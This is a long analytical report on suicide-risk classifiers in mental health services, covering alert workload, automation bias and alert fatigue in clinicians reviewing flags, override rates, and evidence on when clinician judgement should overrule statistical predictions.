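If a classifier has 97% sensitivity and reviewers wrongly close 5% of true flags, the whole system catches about 92% of crises (0.97 × 0.95). The 5% is an assumption, because Cerebral's team did not check the specialists' decisions. In the October figures, it would mean that reviewers closed 26 crises by mistake, more than the 16 the model missed. If the word filter missed another 28, as one of the paper's counts suggests, the whole system would have caught about 88%.

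Review also prevents needless responses. Suppose the specialists correctly closed 90% of the 278 false flags. They would spare 250 people an unnecessary response but miss 26 crises. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if missing a crisis is less than about ten times as bad as responding needlessly, which is easily true when the response is a police visit but probably not when it is a short message asking whether someone is all right. A service whose first response is that mild might do better to message everyone it flags than to let reviewers close flags based on the wording alone.

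### The workload at Kaiser Permanente

Health systems also need staff to respond to flags. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) counted the alerts that a model would have produced at different cutoffs across Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 4.3 million members. The model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days of each of 1.4 million mental health visits, made by about 255,000 patients over one year.

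| Visits that raise an alert | Median alerts per day, all visits | Median alerts per day, first visits only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of risk scores | 162 | 2 |
| Top 1% | 14 | 0 |
| Top 0.5% | 4 | 0 |

At the 5% cutoff, sensitivity was 41% and the positive predictive value was 6.4%. Of 162 alerts in a day, about 10 would precede an attempt within 90 days and about 152 would not. Once a system is live, some of the apparent false positives may be cases where the response prevented an attempt. If each alert took a clinician 15 minutes, clinicians across the region would spend about 40 hours a day on alerts at the 5% cutoff and three and a half hours at the 1% cutoff.

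These counts may be too low for planning elsewhere. The region had about 5,400 mental health visits each weekday, and 5% of that is 270, not 162. This may be because the cutoffs came from the patients used to build the model, and fewer patients in Northern California exceeded them.

Most alerts came from return visits. The median patient had 11 visits in the year, and a patient with a high score one week is likely to have another the next. Counting only first visits cut the median from 162 alerts a day to 2, but limiting alerts to first visits would be dangerous because it would miss anyone whose risk rose later in treatment. A safer rule would raise an alert the first time a patient crosses the threshold and again if the score rises sharply. The median under that rule would probably fall between 2 and 162 alerts a day.

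Kline-Simon and colleagues add that the extra work depends on how many alerts are for patients whose clinicians already know they are in danger. They did not measure this overlap, but the VA's experience with REACH VET suggests it can be large.

### Whether the record-based models are accurate enough to use

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets treatment. They would rather hospitals offer a needs assessment and effective aftercare to every patient who comes in after self-harm. Seyedsalehi and colleagues are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well when tested on new groups of patients. They also report the argument that services with limited resources have to target some patients, and that without a model they do so on clinical judgement alone.

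The two teams disagree mainly about what counts as good performance, and less about the numbers. Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged models mainly on whether they rank patients in the right order and give accurate probabilities. A model can do both well and still produce mostly false flags when the outcome is rare. One of the models they single out, by Simon and colleagues, is probably the one tested at Kaiser Permanente. In that test, the model missed nearly 60% of attempts, and more than nine in ten of its flags were false.

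How many false flags are acceptable depends on the response to a flag. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic analysis of American primary care, which assumed a specificity of 95%. Safety planning and follow-up calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients (one in 125) would attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7% (one in 59). The PPV of 6.4% at Kaiser Permanente is well above both thresholds, but its patients were already in mental health care, and cost-effectiveness also depends on how well the calls and therapy work.

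Spittal and colleagues object that a model with a sensitivity below 50% leaves most of the people who need the treatment without it. This objection is strong where a flag is the only way to get care, but much weaker where a flag adds a phone call to the care everyone already receives, because the patients the model misses are no worse off than before.

The research behind both positions is weak. Spittal and colleagues judged only 3 of their 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that researchers had tested just 14 of the 167 models on a new group of patients. According to Psychiatric Times, Abdelmoteleb, Ghallab and IsHak (2025) examined 23 reviews of AI suicide prediction and rated only one (4%) as highly rigorous. They also criticised the research for mixing suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. These outcomes have very different base rates, so the PPV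 for one is a poor guide to the PPV for the others.

Clinicians' own assessments also produce false alarms, so abandoning the software would not eliminate them. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, about 95% of patients rated high risk by conventional assessments never die by suicide, and nearly half of the patients who die by suicide had been rated low risk.

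## Automation bias and habitual dismissal in crisis decisions

Clinicians misjudge suicide risk even without software, and a software flag can change which mistakes they make. Clinicians who trust the software too much repeat its errors, while those who have seen too many false alarms may dismiss a correct flag without reading it properly.

### Two errors and their causes

Automation bias can make a clinician act on a wrong flag, which is an error of commission. Suppose the night-shift worker had told his therapist in an earlier message that he would hand in his notice that evening. If the clinician on duty has read that message and still sends someone to his home because the software flagged the later one, she has followed the flag despite evidence against it.

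An error of omission happens when someone misses a crisis because no flag appeared. A staff member at Cerebral makes this error if they read a goodbye in a message about cancelled appointments and move on because the message has no flag.

If the man had written nothing else, a clinician who sent help might have made an honest mistake, but she would not have ignored any evidence. To separate honest mistakes from automation bias, researchers often ask people for their own judgement first, then show them the software's output and count how often they abandon a correct answer. Researchers can't do this with Cerebral's records because the specialists saw each message only after the software had flagged it.

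Limited attention is one likely cause of automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when they are doing several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Crisis counsellors often work this way, with several text conversations open. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026), counsellors who used an AI assistant in live conversations reported less mental strain, but they also worried about relying on it too much and losing their skills. These findings are based on the counsellors' impressions rather than a count of errors.

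Trust built on past accuracy is another cause. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied how people respond when software that has been right many times gives wrong advice, or no advice, for the first time. Such trust is reasonable on average. By the Cerebral team's own counts, more than 99.9% of the messages without a flag were harmless, so a staff member who assumed that they were all safe would miss one crisis for every few thousand messages they judged correctly.

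The effect of time pressure is less certain. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and time pressure did not change that rate. Time pressure did seem to make their estimates less accurate when they followed bad advice. That finding has no direct equivalent in flag review, because a crisis label is either right or wrong.

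People may also make less effort when they share responsibility for a task. Staff can assume that the software will catch a crisis, while the specialist assumes that staff will report whatever the software misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, says that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It also lists a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias.

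### The crisis-hotline experiment

In the experiment closest to crisis triage, participants chose between sending the police and sending medical help. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 lay people, mostly through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. They were to call the police only if the man might turn violent, and otherwise to send medical help.

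The researchers randomly varied the man's identity. Versions of the same summary described him as Caucasian or African-American, and either mentioned that he was Muslim or left out his religion. Because the emergency was the same, any consistent difference in how often participants called the police came from his race or religion.

One group of participants decided without AI. The other four received advice from GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained in two versions. The biased version was much more likely to suggest the police for African-American or Muslim men, while the unbiased version did not vary its suggestions by race or religion. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a description, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag at all when the model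 favoured medical help.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| | No AI | Instruction, unbiased | Instruction, biased | Description, unbiased | Description, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American man | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim man | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |
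| Lay people: African-American man | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Lay people: Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Clinicians: model favoured the police | – | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
| Lay people: model favoured the police | – | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Without AI, neither clinicians nor lay people called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men, but both groups did when given biased AI instructions. Clinical experience gave little protection against this bias. If clinicians called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, for example, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 51% of African-American men in the same situation.

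The last two rows show how strongly participants followed the model. An instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, even when it came from the biased model. The biased model's descriptive flags had no detectable effect on clinicians or lay people.

Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive wording left participants enough room to use their own judgement. Clinicians' odds ratio for following the biased model fell from 2.82 to 0.87, a drop far too large to put down to chance. The odds ratio for African-American men fell from 1.54 to 1.12, but this drop could be due to chance because the margins of error overlap widely. The experiment therefore shows that wording changes how closely clinicians follow a model, but not that descriptive wording removes racial bias.

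Descriptive wording may also weaken good advice. Clinicians' odds ratio for following the unbiased model was 2.74 with instructions and 1.57 with descriptions. They still made some use of its descriptive flags but ignored those of the biased model, for which the odds ratio was 0.87. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended the police so often. That is plausible, though the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is close to what chance could produce.

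Vanderbilt's icon and Cerebral's posts were already descriptive, since neither told the clinician what to do. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about software that recommends an escalation, such as a police visit, than about software that marks a message for someone to read.

The setting was artificial because participants read short summaries online, could not question a caller and faced no consequences. The summaries stated the man's race outright, which may have put participants on their guard and hidden a bias they would have shown if a name or voice had only suggested his race. The researchers removed 2,347 duplicate responses from the lay sample and 15 from the clinician sample, so the clinicians' results deserve more confidence. GPT-2's age matters less, because participants saw only its advice, which a newer model could also give.

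### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, studied a slower decision, the choice of an antidepressant. In their study, 220 American clinicians, including 195 psychiatrists, each worked through 17 scenarios based on five invented patients with depression. Five scenarios came without advice, eight had a good recommendation at the top of a list, and four had a poor one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and presented them as the output of machine-learning models.

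Five experts in psychiatric medication had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Without advice, the clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average. Poor advice lowered the average to 0.299, while good advice raised it to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. The clinicians were about as confident after poor advice as without any.

A clinician who accepted every recommendation, including the poor ones, would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians scored 0.356 with advice, almost exactly what they scored alone. A group of clinicians can therefore rely on software both too little and too much, as these clinicians ignored most of the good advice and still lost accuracy when the advice was poor.

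Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. This scepticism about the software did not lead to better decisions, as greater familiarity was associated with more confidence but slightly lower accuracy.

The experts' ratings are a debatable reference standard. Without the software, the clinicians' average was below the score for a merely fair choice, so they often disagreed with the experts.

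Jacobs and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped clinicians to recognise poor advice. Clinicians' average score was lowest, at 0.262, when poor advice came with four details from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. They averaged 0.298 when poor advice came without an explanation. The margins of error overlap, so the explanation may not have made matters worse, but it clearly didn't protect clinicians from the poor advice.

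Clinicians nevertheless want such explanations. *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (Brown, Benhamou and colleagues, 2020) surveyed mental health clinicians about suicide-risk flags, and 94% preferred to know which features had caused a flag. Only 68 of the 139 participants gave complete data. A list of features could help clinicians decide what to ask a patient, even if it doesn't help them judge whether the flag is right.

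Psychiatrists don't always favour a computer's advice. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* reports a preference for human support in an experiment on decision support in depression care. Stated preferences are an unreliable guide to behaviour, though. Clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment rated the poor recommendations as less helpful but still chose worse drugs after seeing them.

### Faulty advice in other fields of medicine

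Experiments in other fields also show that wrong advice lowers accuracy. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo this loss.

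Training may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT-4o's suggestions available. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received sound suggestions. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

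Only three of the six cases had faulty suggestions, so the loss on those three may have been about 28 points, assuming the errors did not affect the other three. The loss occurred even though the physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT. About 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that faulty suggestions are worse than sound ones, but not whether they are worse than none.

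In a later trial, researchers tried to make physicians more selective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians who saw ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions for six cases, with deliberate errors in three of the suggestions. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. But the ratings gave them new information about which suggestions were wrong, so they may have moved their trust from one automated output to another. A service that added a second model's rating to each crisis flag would have to find out what happens when both models are wrong.

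Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer can also mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no cited source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

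The physicians themselves rated the sources after reading the AI's answer, and those already convinced by the answer might have judged the sources more generously. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the citations caused the change. Highlighted text in a crisis flag is similar to a citation. When software highlights the words "after tonight I'm done", the reviewer sees real evidence from the patient, which may make a wrong classification more convincing.

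Reported rates of automation bias also depend on the denominator. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to harmful effect in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so they adopted its error to harmful effect in about 10% of the cases where they could have. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%. They had been right and the AI wrong in only 48 decisions, so the rate among those was about 35%.

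Errors of omission would look even rarer in crisis screening. If Cerebral's staff had overlooked all 17 missed crises in the team's failure analysis, these errors would have been less than 0.02% of all messages. A service should therefore report them as a share of the crises that the software missed.

Only the experiments on hotline calls and antidepressants measured clinicians' decisions about mental health, and neither involved judging whether a person was suicidal. The other trials suggest what might happen in flag review, but they could understate or overstate the software's influence. Tissue samples and written cases usually contain enough evidence for the right answer, while a short message may not, which gives the software's label more influence. But a crisis clinician can ask the person what they meant, which could reduce that influence.

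### Alert fatigue and override rates

Clinicians come to trust software that is usually right, and they can learn to dismiss its alerts when they are usually wrong. The model at Kaiser Permanente Northern California had a positive predictive value of 6.4%. If its flags were independent, a clinician who opened ten would have about an even chance that none came before a suicide attempt. At Cerebral, where two in three flags were true, the chance of ten false flags in a row would be about 1 in 50,000.

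A correct flag based on records can also look false for weeks. The Kaiser model predicts attempts within 90 days, and a clinician may never hear about an attempt that happens in the third month. Her experience will then make the flags seem even less useful than they are.

Alert fatigue can develop even when each clinician sees few alerts. At the 5% cutoff, the region had 162 alerts a day across about 5,400 visits, or one for every 33 visits. A clinician with eight visits a day would see an alert about every four working days but a true one only about every three months. The alerts would add little to her workload, but she would have little reason to expect the next one to be true.

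The same person can develop both automation bias and a habit of dismissing flags. Someone at Cerebral who worked with flagged and unflagged messages would have seen that a third of the flags were false and that unflagged messages were almost always safe. She could come to distrust flags and to assume that any message without one was safe, and either habit would cause her to miss crises.

Hospitals often track alert fatigue through the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians don't act on. The rate alone is weak evidence of a model's quality because it also depends on how the alerts are displayed. In the Vanderbilt trial, the same model had an override rate of 58% with the pop-up and 96% with the icon alone, according to counts in The Educated Patient's *Interruptive alerts boost suicide risk screenings by over 10x, study finds*. A manager who saw only the 96% might have scrapped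 the model because of a problem with the icon.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. If they acted on every true flag and overrode every false one, their override rate would be 1 minus the positive predictive value, or 34% at Cerebral and about 94% at Kaiser Permanente.

Suppose two clinicians each receive 1,000 flags from a model with a PPV of 6.4%, so that 64 are true. Both override 904.

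| | True flags overridden | False flags overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who reads each flag carefully | 4 of 64 | 900 of 936 | 90.4% |
| Clinician who overrides at random | 58 of 64 | 846 of 936 | 90.4% |

The careful clinician misses 4 true flags and the careless one misses 58, but an auditor who looked only at the rate could not tell them apart. The auditor would also need to know which flags were true.

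Clinicians may also be right to override a true flag, for example when the patient is already getting the care the flag would prompt. A low override rate is not reassuring in itself. Clinicians who act on nearly every flag from a model with a PPV of 6.4% are either responding so mildly that false flags hardly matter or following the software without checking.

### What a one-minute label shows

At Cerebral, specialists assigned half of their labels within about a minute of the Slack post. That minute included noticing the post, so they spent even less time on the decision.

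More reading time would not help with some messages. The night-shift worker's ten words take a few seconds to read, and rereading them would not show whether he is leaving his job or in danger.

A quick label is riskier when it closes a flag than when it confirms one, because the review may then end without anyone contacting the person. Swaminathan and colleagues reported a single median time for both actions, so closures could have been careful and confirmations quick, or the reverse.

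In the published figures, the specialists marked about a third of the flags as false, so they weren't giving every flag the same answer. The share they confirmed varied from 48% to 85% a day, but with about 26 flags a day, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 47% to 85% over a month. The daily figures therefore give no sign that the specialists' standards changed from day to day, although they could have made the same mistakes every day.

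Comparing review times across easy and difficult messages would provide better evidence. An efficient reviewer labels "I want to die" quickly and takes longer over "I'm done", while a reviewer who works by habit spends about the same time on both. Cerebral had the text and timing of each message and could have had independent readers rate how ambiguous each one was.

A second reader who takes more time and hasn't seen the original labels could also relabel a sample of the messages. Easy messages get quick labels, so quick labels will probably have fewer errors overall. The analyst should therefore compare quick and slow labels only among messages of similar difficulty. If the quick labels are wrong more often in that comparison, the reviewers are going too fast.

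Records of when staff open a patient's chart would provide another check. A reviewer may reasonably confirm a crisis without opening the chart, but one who closes an ambiguous message without opening the chart has relied on the wording alone. Researchers can observe attention more directly in a simulation, although a person can look at a sentence without thinking about it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, equipment recorded where physicians looked as they treated simulated intensive-care patients and received safe and unsafe AI recommendations.

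To test for alert fatigue, an analyst could check whether a specialist is more likely to close a message after a run of false flags than after a run of true ones. Earlier flags provide almost no information about the next patient, so they should not affect the specialist's decision when the messages are similar.

A service could measure the error rate most directly by mixing invented messages with known answers into a specialist's queue. If she correctly confirms all 60 invented crises, her true rate of wrongly closing such messages is probably below 5%. The service would have to make sure the test messages never delayed a real one and were as ambiguous as the messages patients send. Specialists would do very well on a test made up of obvious crises, but it would not cover the night-shift worker's case.

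## When clinicians' judgement is better than the classification

A reviewer who reads every message carefully can still be wrong to overrule the software. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when an expert should depart from a statistical prediction, and the American psychologist Paul Meehl shaped that debate with a 1954 book. He compared experts who weigh information about a person in their heads with formulas that give each fact a fixed weight. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, he concluded early on that the research strongly favoured the formula. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl counted 136 studies and wrote that no more than 5% favoured the expert. Many of the rest could have been ties.

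A formula treats the same fact the same way every time, and its developers set the weights by checking them against what happened to earlier patients. A clinician may weigh a past suicide attempt differently on a busy night, and often never learns what happened to the patient.

Meehl accepted that clinicians should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. It would be sensible to drop the formula's prediction, because a broken leg is easy to verify, almost certainly keeps him at home, and is too rare for the formula to have taken into account. Meehl worried that clinicians would find such exceptions far too often.

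### Broken legs in a crisis

The strength of evidence a clinician needs to override a flag depends on how likely the flag was to be true and on what the clinician is deciding. About two in three of Cerebral's flags were real crises, which is odds of 2 to 1. The team treated one missed crisis as being as bad as 20 false alarms, so a flag warrants a response unless the odds of a real crisis fall below 1 to 20. To close a typical flag, a clinician therefore has to cut the odds by a factor of 40, which takes a fact 40 times as common among false flags as among true ones. Calling off a police visit takes much weaker evidence. If a needless visit is half as bad as a missed crisis, the cutoff is odds of 1 to 2, and a fact four times as common among false flags is enough.

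By that test, a song lyric is weaker evidence than it looks. A clinician who recognises the line knows an innocent explanation that a text classifier may miss. But people in despair quote songs too, and lyrics are unlikely to be 40 times as common in false flags. The lyric is a good reason to hold back the police and ask the texter what he meant. His answer may be much stronger evidence. If the night-shift worker replies that he handed in his notice an hour ago and starts a day job on Monday, that comes close to a broken-leg case.

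A safety plan already in place doesn't show that a flag is false. Clinicians usually draw up these plans with patients who have been in danger, so a plan is, if anything, evidence that the crisis is real. The plan can be a reason to close the flag once someone has confirmed that the patient is currently using it, but not to reverse the classification, since the service may later retrain the model on the changed label.

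A new loss can justify escalating a patient whom the system didn't flag. A patient whose wife left him on Sunday may have the same record-based score on Monday as the week before. If that score was 0.5% and the cutoff is 2%, as at Vanderbilt, the separation would have to raise his odds about fourfold to justify a flag. Separations and redundancies are common, and most people who go through one don't attempt suicide, so a clinician who escalated after every loss would escalate far too many patients. A loss together with a stated intention to die is a stronger reason to escalate.

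### How well clinicians predict suicide attempts

A clinician who overrules a score on a general impression of the patient needs that impression to be accurate. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a large test of this at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Between 2019 and 2023, 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals assessed 89,957 patients with a structured interview about suicidal thoughts, plans, behaviour and intent, then rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers checked which patients came to an emergency department after a suicide attempt within 90 days.

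The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC) that plots a rating's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible cutoff. If one patient who attempted suicide and one who didn't are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the clinician had given the first patient the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. A perfect rating has an AUC of 1, and coin flips have an AUC of 0.5.

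| Where the clinician assessed the patient | Attempt within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hospital ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models used 87 items that the clinicians had recorded in the interviews. The clinicians had therefore asked useful questions, but they lost much of the accuracy when they condensed the answers into a single rating. This fits Meehl's argument closely, since the formula used information the clinicians had gathered and was more accurate than they were.

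The rating's design may explain some of the gap. Its four categories produce many ties, which a model with a continuous score avoids. Clinicians who wrote "high" may also have meant the risk that night rather than over the next 90 days. Patients rated high probably got more care, which may have prevented some attempts and made correct ratings look wrong. This affects the models less because the researchers fitted them to outcomes that already reflected the care patients received.

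Clinicians did worst in the emergency department, possibly because most people assessed there are already in serious distress and are hard to tell apart. Cerebral's model had the same difficulty with messages from patients close to a crisis. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) studied 1,818 patients who came to an emergency department with psychiatric problems in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*. The clinicians' AUC was 0.67 for suicide attempts within a month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. Judgement this accurate is useful for deciding whom to see first, but it is far too weak to justify cancelling a flag.

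The software also did better in an Australian study. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* followed 7,399 patients and found that a record-based model identified high-risk patients much better than clinicians who used an 18-point checklist. This is limited evidence about clinicians' free judgement, because they may have noticed things the checklist did not cover.

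Clinicians also miss a lot when they read a patient's words without meeting the patient. In *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (2024), a team led by Lee asked six senior clinicians at the telehealth company Brightside to read what patients had written about their feelings at intake and pick out those who had reported suicidal thoughts with a plan. From the text alone, the clinicians found 53% of these patients, and 70% of their picks were correct. After they learned whether each patient had attempted suicide before, the figures rose to 59% and 77%.

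GPT-4, given the same text, found 62% of these patients with a PPV of 60%. When it was also given the history of attempts, its sensitivity fell to 59% and its PPV to 54%. Much stronger models have since replaced that version of GPT-4, so the comparison is weak evidence about current software. The clinicians' results are still relevant to flag review because one fact from the record improved their decisions. A specialist who closes an ambiguous message without opening the chart therefore misses useful evidence.

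### What a patient's answers add

Clinicians have the clearest advantage when they obtain information the model lacks. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) compared Vanderbilt's record-based model with the Columbia questions, which nurses typically asked in person. The data came from 120,398 hospital visits that took place before clinicians could see the model's scores. The table gives the AUC for suicide attempts.

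| Prediction based on | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Patient's answers | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Both, combined by a simple rule | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The answers were much better than the record at predicting attempts in the next week, but this advantage had almost disappeared by six months. The 7-day figures are based on only 84 attempts.

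The rule in the bottom row resembles a policy for overrides. The researchers used the score based on the patient's answers if the patient reported any suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and otherwise kept the score based on the record. An alarming answer could replace a low score, but a reassuring answer did not change a high one. A plain average of the two scores did better on a measure that gives more weight to the patients ranked highest, so the rule isn't the best choice for every purpose.

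The published figures also show how much each kind of answer changes the odds of an attempt. Patients had reported no suicidal thoughts or behaviour at the visits before about 31% of attempts within 30 days, and at about 96% of visits with no later attempt. Dividing 31% by 96% shows that a denial cuts the odds to about a third. Patients had reported current suicidal intent or recent suicidal behaviour at the visits before 54% of attempts, but at only 2.3% of other visits, so an answer like that multiplies the odds by about 23.

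Suppose a clinician asks these questions of a patient with a score of 3%, about the average for flagged patients in the later Vanderbilt trial. A denial would lower the risk to about 1%, below the 2% cutoff. A patient who scored 10% would still have a risk of about 3.5% after a denial, so the clinician would have no good reason to close the flag. If an unflagged patient with a score of 0.2% reported suicidal intent, the risk would rise to about 4.5%.

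These calculations depend on the scores being accurate and on a patient's answer being equally informative at every score, and both assumptions may be false. A flagged patient who fears an involuntary hospital stay has a reason to deny suicidal thoughts, which would make the denial weaker evidence.

Some suicide researchers argue that the right rule for overrides depends on whether the clinician and the model are estimating the same danger. If they are, a clinician who reviews flagged patients can improve on the score, and it makes sense to let her overrule it. But the model may be better at identifying people whose risk lasts for months, and the clinician at recognising someone in danger tonight. Or the model may work best for patients with a known diagnosis and the clinician for patients without one. In either case her reassurance is weak evidence against the flag, and a service should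 respond when either of them raises the alarm. The Vanderbilt results lean towards this second view, since patients' answers and their records predicted risk better together than apart, and each was stronger over a different period.

### How far clinicians agree

Two clinicians may also judge the same words differently. Bentley, Belli and colleagues measured this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) while validating VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each. They scored the chatbot on five points, such as whether it noticed the danger and whether it guided the user to human help. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

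Agreement between the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two clinicians who rated the same point disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed about 72% of the time, which gives an alpha of roughly 0.77. Researchers generally treat anything above 0.70 as reliable. But at least one of the three clinicians dissented on a quarter of the points, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

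Those ratings concern the chatbot's behaviour. The clinicians also judged how suicidal each simulated user was, which is closer to reviewing a flag. Their judgement matched the level written into the user's profile in 149 of 208 ratings (72%). In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician saw less risk than the profile specified. The study can't show whether the clinicians underestimated the danger or the software playing the user failed to express it.

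Bentley and colleagues then had language models rate the same conversations. Agreement between GPT-4o and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the group of clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. But the four models missed 15% to 23% of the cases that most clinicians had rated as potentially very harmful. The researchers and the clinicians worked for Spring Health, a mental health company, so a test by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

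If experienced clinicians with a detailed scoring guide disagree this often, one specialist's label is an unreliable reference standard. A flawless classifier would appear to be wrong 5% of the time if reviewers mislabelled 5% of messages, and each apparent mistake would look like a successful override. Agreement between two reviewers is better evidence, but reviewers with the same training may make the same mistakes.

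### Call workers and wrong risk scores

In several experiments, wrong AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Field evidence from a child-protection hotline is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. The stakes resemble those of crisis triage. An investigation burdens a family, while a missed case can end in a child's death (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021).

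From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later found that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

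The workers used the scores but did not follow them blindly. They investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. The difference was larger when the software underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had apparently recognised real danger that the displayed scores understated.

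They were worse at clearing families the software had wrongly flagged. They still investigated most cases given the mandatory label by mistake, and below the highest scores, they treated overestimated and correct scores much the same. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this.

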